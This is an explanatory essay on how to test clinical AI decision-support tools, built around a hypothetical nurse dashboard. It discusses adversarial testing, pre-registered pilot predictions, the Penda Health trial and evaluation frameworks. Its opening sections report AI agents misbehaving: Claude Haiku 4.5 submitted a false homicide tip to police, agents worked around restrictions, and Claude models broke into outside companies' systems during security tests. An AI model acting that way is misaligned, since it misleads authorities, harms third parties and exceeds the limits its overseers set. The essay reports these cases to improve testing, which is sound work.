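A nurse sees the dashboard's label before it affects the patient, but AI agents act directly and can do things that no worker would think of doing. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes one example. Anthropic had given Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, the job of "generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages". One page was about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and included a police form for tips.

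Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the tip. The model wrote that it might have information and that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the street named on the page, though the website gave no description. Anthropic's instructions forbade the model to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy things or submit anything destructive, but did not mention forms.

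A detective interviewed about difficult cases could describe liars, honest mistakes and people hoping for a reward, but probably wouldn't describe a witness who has no interest in the case and is filling in the form as an exercise. The harm was small because the police website marked the agent's tip as spam and nobody investigated it. The incident is therefore evidence that agents behave in unexpected ways, not that they do great damage.

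Other actions in the report look more familiar. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) explains that most were forms of "persistence", Anthropic's term for working around a restriction instead of stopping when a task can't be completed as given. Hospital staff do this too, for example by using a colleague's login when their own fails. Interviewers who ask nurses about such shortcuts may learn which restrictions an agent might try to get around if it has access to the same systems.

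If a later version of the dashboard can order blood tests, call a doctor or write in a patient's notes, the builders should give it a list of permitted actions rather than forbidden ones. A list of permitted actions can leave out "submit a form to the police" even if nobody foresees the false tip. The test should also record everything the agent does, because a scorer who checks only whether the nurse reached the right patient would miss an unnecessary blood test ordered for someone else.

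### Looking beyond the interviews

Adversarial testing, or deliberately trying to make the assistant fail, fills the largest gap. The builders could run the dashboard on the records of 20,000 past patients. At 5 false reassurances per 1,000 patients, they would find about 100. Several nurses would then judge those patients' charts without seeing the label. The patients whom every nurse judges correctly are the cases missing from the interviews, in which the assistant fails but an unaided nurse doesn't. The builders should add these cases to the joint test, with the dashboard's real output.

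Past records can also miss failures, because someone may have corrected the faulty readings that would confuse the dashboard on a live ward. The builders can put such faults back by deleting a blood result, freezing a heart rate for 90 minutes or swapping two patients' sensors. Adding faults this way shows what can go wrong but not how often, and the testers still have to think of the faults.

Usage logs record what the assistant did, including things nobody imagined. But a search has to cover the right logs and recognise the failure. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts that found three incidents in which Claude models broke into outside companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. The search missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access, which contained a fourth incident from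 January. Anthropic found it only in August, while preparing transcripts for METR.

Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. That is only partly reassuring, because a search that caught half of all such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time ($0.5^4$). The chance would be higher if the four were alike, and all of them came from tests built by the same partner.

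Incident reports cover only failures that someone notices, so test builders should not assume that few reports mean few failures. The Philadelphia police had the false tip in their records from 18 July, but Fortune reports that they knew nothing about it until Anthropic told them in October. Reports are still valuable for failures with visible consequences, and staff can describe circumstances that a log would leave out.

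Some failures will get past all of these methods. Morey, Rayo and Woods argue in AI Frontiers that no test before deployment can cover the variety of real situations, and that fixing each fault as it appears can introduce new ones. They recommend focusing on whether professionals can recognise and recover from failures that nobody expected. For the dashboard, such a test would give nurses a kind of fault they haven't been warned about, such as the frozen heart rate, and measure how long they take to doubt the screen, what they check and whether they reach the patient in time.

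A nurse who recovers from a frozen reading may still miss swapped sensors, so the builders should use several unrelated faults and keep them secret. They should also include nights when nothing goes wrong, so that nurses don't watch the screen more suspiciously than they would at work. If nurses do badly, a better dashboard may help more than better training. According to Ohio State University, the team's first principle for designing such tools is that a machine should show people how it fails to match the world, even when it can't detect the mismatch itself. A dashboard that displays the time of each patient's last new reading would let a nurse spot the frozen heart rate without knowing that this fault exists.

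## Checking the test against real use and keeping it current

Even in a realistic test, nurses know that their choices can't hurt anyone. To find out whether the results hold at work, the builders have to put the dashboard on a ward and compare what happens there with what the test led them to expect.

### Writing down predictions before a pilot

Almost any result can look like a success in hindsight, so the builders should write down numerical predictions before the pilot begins. If the pilot covers 20,000 labels and the dashboard gives 5 false reassurances per 1,000, there will be about 100 false reassurances. If nurses in the joint test followed 15% of the dashboard's real errors, they should follow about 15 of these on the ward. With chance variation alone, the count would usually fall between 8 and 23. A count of 40 would suggest that the test had understated the danger, perhaps because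 nurses check less when they are tired.

The builders should make a separate prediction for each kind of failure, because a predicted total can be right by luck if it overestimates one kind of error and underestimates another. If nurses in the test followed the label more often when a patient was deteriorating slowly than when a blood result was missing, the builders should predict the same pattern on the ward. Someone outside the project should hold a dated copy of the predictions, and the staff who count the errors should not see it.

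### Choosing an outcome

Using outcomes that the ward already records, such as emergency transfers and the times of observations, takes the least work. Transfers matter more, but they are usually too rare for a pilot to detect a difference. For an 80% chance of detecting a fall in transfers from 2% to 1.5%, the pilot would need about 10,800 patients in each group. If nurses reassess 30% of deteriorating patients late, an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 20% would require about 290 such patients in each group. Both sample sizes would be higher in practice, because outcomes for patients who share a nurse are not independent.

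Whether an assistant appears to help can also depend on which outcome is measured. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) had 21 health workers at two Nigerian clinics write a care plan for each patient, then revise it after feedback from a language model. A physician examined and treated the same patient, then rated both plans without knowing which was which. Academic physicians, who saw only the written notes, preferred the revised plans. The physicians who had treated the patients saw little or no improvement, and laboratory tests showed no significant rise in the detection of malaria, urinary infections or anaemia.

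The health workers followed about a third of the model's recommendations and were only slightly better than chance at picking the ones that brought their plans closer to the physician's. They still overwhelmingly described the feedback as helpful. A hospital that relied on its staff's opinions or on reviews of their notes would have called the tool a success. The dashboard's builders should rely on monitor logs and clinicians who see the patients.

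### The Penda Health trial

A trial in Kenya tracked what happened to the patients. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues tested AI Consult, a tool used by the clinic network Penda Health, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. The language model GPT-4o reads a clinician's notes during the visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal, with advice if it finds a problem. The researchers randomly assigned the tool to 52 of 103 clinical officers, who hold a three-year diploma and see patients on their own. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 clinics between April and July 2025.

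The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, such as coming back with unresolved symptoms or needing emergency care. PATH, the trial's sponsor, announced this aim in advance on its page *Large Language Model-Assisted Clinicians versus Unassisted Clinicians in Clinical Decision Making*. Research assistants phoned the patients, and family physicians judged the reported events without knowing which group each patient was in.

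Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment matters because some clinics supplied far more patients to one group than the other. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) calls the adjusted result a 23% decrease in failures, which is easy to misread because the unadjusted rate was slightly higher with the tool.

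The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%, so it could easily miss a modest benefit. Bilal Mateen, a co-author, told Michigan Public that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people. He is working to introduce the tool in other countries.

The tool did improve the officers' notes. In 2,000 records, the odds that the physicians rated a diagnosis as appropriate were 1.74 times as high with the tool as without it. The physicians also judged about 92% of 1,000 red alerts to be mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, but officers fully followed only 19.5% of them and ignored 23.2%.

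### Whether earlier tests had anticipated the result

Tests of models on their own would have led people to expect more. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models and Clinicians Using Locally Generated Primary Healthcare Vignettes*, physicians rated answers to 507 Kenyan cases. Five models beat local clinicians on 9 of 11 criteria. For following guidelines, each model scored at least 4.25 out of 5, while the clinicians scored 2.86. In *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, Rutunda, Williams and colleagues collected 5,609 questions from community health workers in Rwanda. GPT-4o averaged 4.48 out of 5 on a sample of these questions, also above local clinicians.

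Neither study was designed to predict the Penda trial, and the Kenyan results came out only after the trial had finished enrolling patients. No clinician used a model in either test, so neither could measure how often officers would ignore good advice.

An earlier study at Penda came much closer. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared clinicians with and without AI Consult across 39,849 patient visits. Physicians who reviewed the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. The randomised trial found the same pattern of better records and no clear benefit to patients. GPT-4.1's review of the records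 showed larger error reductions of 19% and 22%, so a hospital that relied on a model grader would have expected too much from the tool.

Average scores also hid serious failures. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwanik and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 1,469 of Penda's records from 2024. The tool's guidance agreed with local guidelines in 99% of them, but 115 (7.8%) contained an actively harmful recommendation, and 67 of those recommendations ended up in the clinician's final notes. The tool fully removed a risk from the clinician's own notes in 118 cases, about as often as it gave harmful advice.

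Penda's own audit of 100 cases, described by Korom and colleagues, had found no harmful advice. If the true rate was 7.8%, the chance of finding none in 100 cases would be about 1 in 3,000. The two sets of reviewers probably had different standards for harm, so the builders should agree on a definition before the pilot and use it in both the test and the field.

None of these tests came from interviews about difficult cases, so the Penda results are not direct evidence for or against that method.

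### Comparing several assistants or sites

One assistant can show whether a particular prediction was right, but not whether assistants with better test scores generally do better at work. Suppose several hospitals pilot six assistants, and the correlation between test score and field outcome is 0.7. The usual 95% interval for a correlation $r$ among $n$ assistants is

$$\tanh\left(\operatorname{artanh}(r) \pm \frac{1.96}{\sqrt{n-3}}\right)$$

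If the correlation between test scores and performance on the ward is $r = 0.7$ across $n = 6$ assistants, its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.26 to 0.96. The test could be an almost perfect guide, or assistants that score well could do slightly worse on the ward. With nine assistants the interval would just exclude zero (0.07 to 0.93). With 20 it would run from 0.37 to 0.87, but few hospitals could pilot that many.

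Hospitals will also want to pilot only the assistants that did well on the test. This is sensible for patients, but it narrows the range of scores, which usually weakens the correlation. A simpler check is to predict the exact order of a few assistants. With four assistants, a random guess has a 1 in 24 chance of getting the whole order right.

The builders could instead pilot one dashboard on many wards and see whether the test predicts where nurses will struggle. But the wards will differ in other ways. *Designing for situated AI-human decision making* (Wilson, Scott and colleagues, 2024) examines software that suggests how urgently British family doctors' practices should see patients. Medical staff made the decisions at some practices and administrative staff at others. On some visits, the evaluators struggled to find anyone using the new features. A test built around doctors would have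 been little use for understanding the practices where administrative staff decided.

### CIRCLE, stage by stage

*CIRCLE*, published in February 2026, sets out a six-stage protocol that runs from the first interviews to long-term monitoring. Its name comes from the stages, which the paper illustrates with a chatbot in schools.

| Stage | What evaluators do | Written output |
|---|---|---|
| Contextualize | Ask school leaders, teachers and communities what they want and fear, and define each concern, such as over-reliance | Context brief |
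| Identify | Choose the methods, scenarios and participants that could provide the evidence | Evaluation design plan |
| Represent | Have varied groups use the chatbot, and run automated tests alongside them | Evaluation execution plan |
| Compare | Count relevant behaviour, such as whether teachers check AI-written quizzes, and compare it with the automated results | Findings synthesis report |
| Learn | Interpret the findings with the people affected and explain them in plain language | Stakeholder insights brief |
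| Extend | Monitor districts, schools, classrooms and individuals, and use the results to revise the first stage | Continuous monitoring plan |

The protocol is a useful checklist, especially because each stage produces a document for the next. But it doesn't call for developing scoring rubrics until the fourth stage, after people have used the system, when the results may influence the standard.

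Holmes and colleagues expand the first stage into a method for planning tests. Their context brief also records how the tool might cause each effect, what remains uncertain, and which questions evaluators can answer from the AI's output alone. It links the evidence to decisions such as whether to start, expand or end a deployment. For example, the brief could state how many missed patients would lead the hospital to switch off the dashboard.

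*Real-World AI Evaluation* proposes large standing panels for the stage in which people use the system. Thousands of participants would work through tasks remotely, and scripted chatbot sessions would cover the same scenarios. The records would show when participants ignored the AI, overrode it or went back to their old way of working. A hospital could sponsor a panel of qualified nurses to get a larger sample than its own staff could provide, but nurses working remotely wouldn't have patients to look after.

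The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has also drafted a four-stage planning method for organisations that want to design their own tests. *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), a notice from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), describes the draft. NIST accepted comments on it until October 2026.

### What has been tried

Evaluators have long used interviews, field trials and monitoring separately, but the full CIRCLE sequence is still a proposal. Its school example and the hiring example in Holmes and colleagues are only illustrations. The organisation behind the large panels is still developing them and has reported no trial results.

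The closest thing to a trial is a NIST pilot that Amironesei, Godil and colleagues describe in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*. Five organisations submitted seven applications for finding television information without spoilers, planning meals or planning trips. NIST tested the applications with fixed prompts, with people trying to make them break their rules, and with people using them normally.

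NIST (2025) published example risk scores for three applications, on a scale where 10 is the highest risk. The trip planner scored 0.72 with fixed prompts and 2.36 in normal use, and the television application scored 2.29 and 4.29. The meal planner scored lower in normal use, at 2.80 compared with 6.30 for fixed prompts. Its fixed prompts were all about one Fourth of July meal, so they could hardly represent everything people ask about food. The pilot shows that evaluators can run the three kinds of test together and that the results can differ a good deal. It did not follow workers on the job, so it can't show which kind of test best predicts real use.

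### When to interview experts again

New interviews are necessary when the decision, the information available or the division of work changes. Many other changes require only a new round of testing.

| Change | What the builders should do |
|---|---|
| New model behind the same display | Run it on every scenario, replace the stored output and repeat the joint test |
| New wording, colours or timing of alerts | Repeat the joint test |
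| New treatment guideline | Have the expert panel judge the affected scenarios again |
| New staffing, rounds or division of work | Interview nurses who have worked the new way |
| New kinds of patient, or new powers such as ordering tests | Interview nurses about those patients or tasks |

The timing of alerts affects whether people can use the advice. Clinicians had to click a button to run the first version of AI Consult, and they used it in only about 60% of visits. Penda made the next version run automatically. Korom and colleagues report that some alerts in testing came after the clinician had explained the next steps to the patient, when it was awkward to change them.

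A small change to the workflow can alter decisions even without AI. The practices that Wilson and colleagues studied replaced urgency labels such as "24-hour" and "3-day" with "urgent", "soon" and "routine" before switching on the software's suggestions. The proportion of patients at each level of urgency shifted significantly, although the old labels mapped directly onto the new ones. A hospital should therefore make any such changes and measure how the ward performs before switching on the dashboard. Otherwise the builders may credit the dashboard with an effect of those changes.

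### Holding cases back and keeping them secret

The builders should keep some cases unseen to check whether an assistant does suspiciously well on the others. How many they need depends on the gap they want to detect. If an assistant gets 90% of 40 exposed cases right, the builders could reliably detect a problem with 20 unseen cases only if its score on those fell to about 56%. With 60 exposed and 60 unseen cases, they could detect a fall to about 70%. For a collection of 60 accounts, holding back 20 is a reasonable minimum, but it will reveal only serious leaks. All variants of an account must be either exposed or held back together, because an assistant that has seen one has effectively seen them all.

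A secure testing service can keep test cases hidden from developers. ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* (2026) describes one that began in July 2026, where developers submit models that NIST runs on hidden data. Defense One (2026) reports that data contributors must supply original material that is not public. The programme began with three image-analysis tasks, and NIST's road map calls for fully automated tests. A service like this could run the model-only part of the dashboard test, but not the part with nurses.

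For that part, the hospital should run the assistant on its own computers or under a contract that forbids the vendor to keep the test data or train on it. This matters even more for a chatbot, because nurses reveal the case every time they type a question. The builders can also put the same unusual string of characters in every file, which helps developers exclude the files from training data. If a model can later complete the string, the files have probably leaked. Nurses also talk to each other, so the builders should record who has seen each case and use different cases when they next test the same ward.

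### Retiring and replacing cases

A case is useful in the joint test if nurses do better on it with good output than with misleading output. In the design with 40 nurses, only about seven see each version of a scenario, so one round of testing is too small to show that this difference has disappeared. The builders should combine results from several rounds or hospitals. If 40 nurses have seen each version and 80% are right with either, the measured difference is zero, with a margin of error of about 18 percentage points. It is then reasonable to consider retiring the case.

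What to do next depends on why the difference disappeared. If nearly everyone is right with either version, nurses may have learned to catch the error, or they may have heard about the case. Testing them on a new case with the same cue can show which. If nearly everyone is wrong, the cue may be unreadable or the official answer out of date, so an expert should review the case before anyone drops it. If the assistant no longer makes the error, the builders can remove the case from the nurses' test but still run it automatically on each new version of the assistant, because an update could bring the error back.

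Replacing a quarter of the 60 cases each year would take 15 new accounts. At the sepsis team's rate, that means about nine interviews, or up to 18 hours of experts' time. Another 15 or so cases should stay the same from year to year, so the builders can tell whether a change in the average score comes from the assistant or from the new cases. They can publish the retired cases, with permission and without identifying details, so that outsiders can judge the test without seeing the cases still in use.
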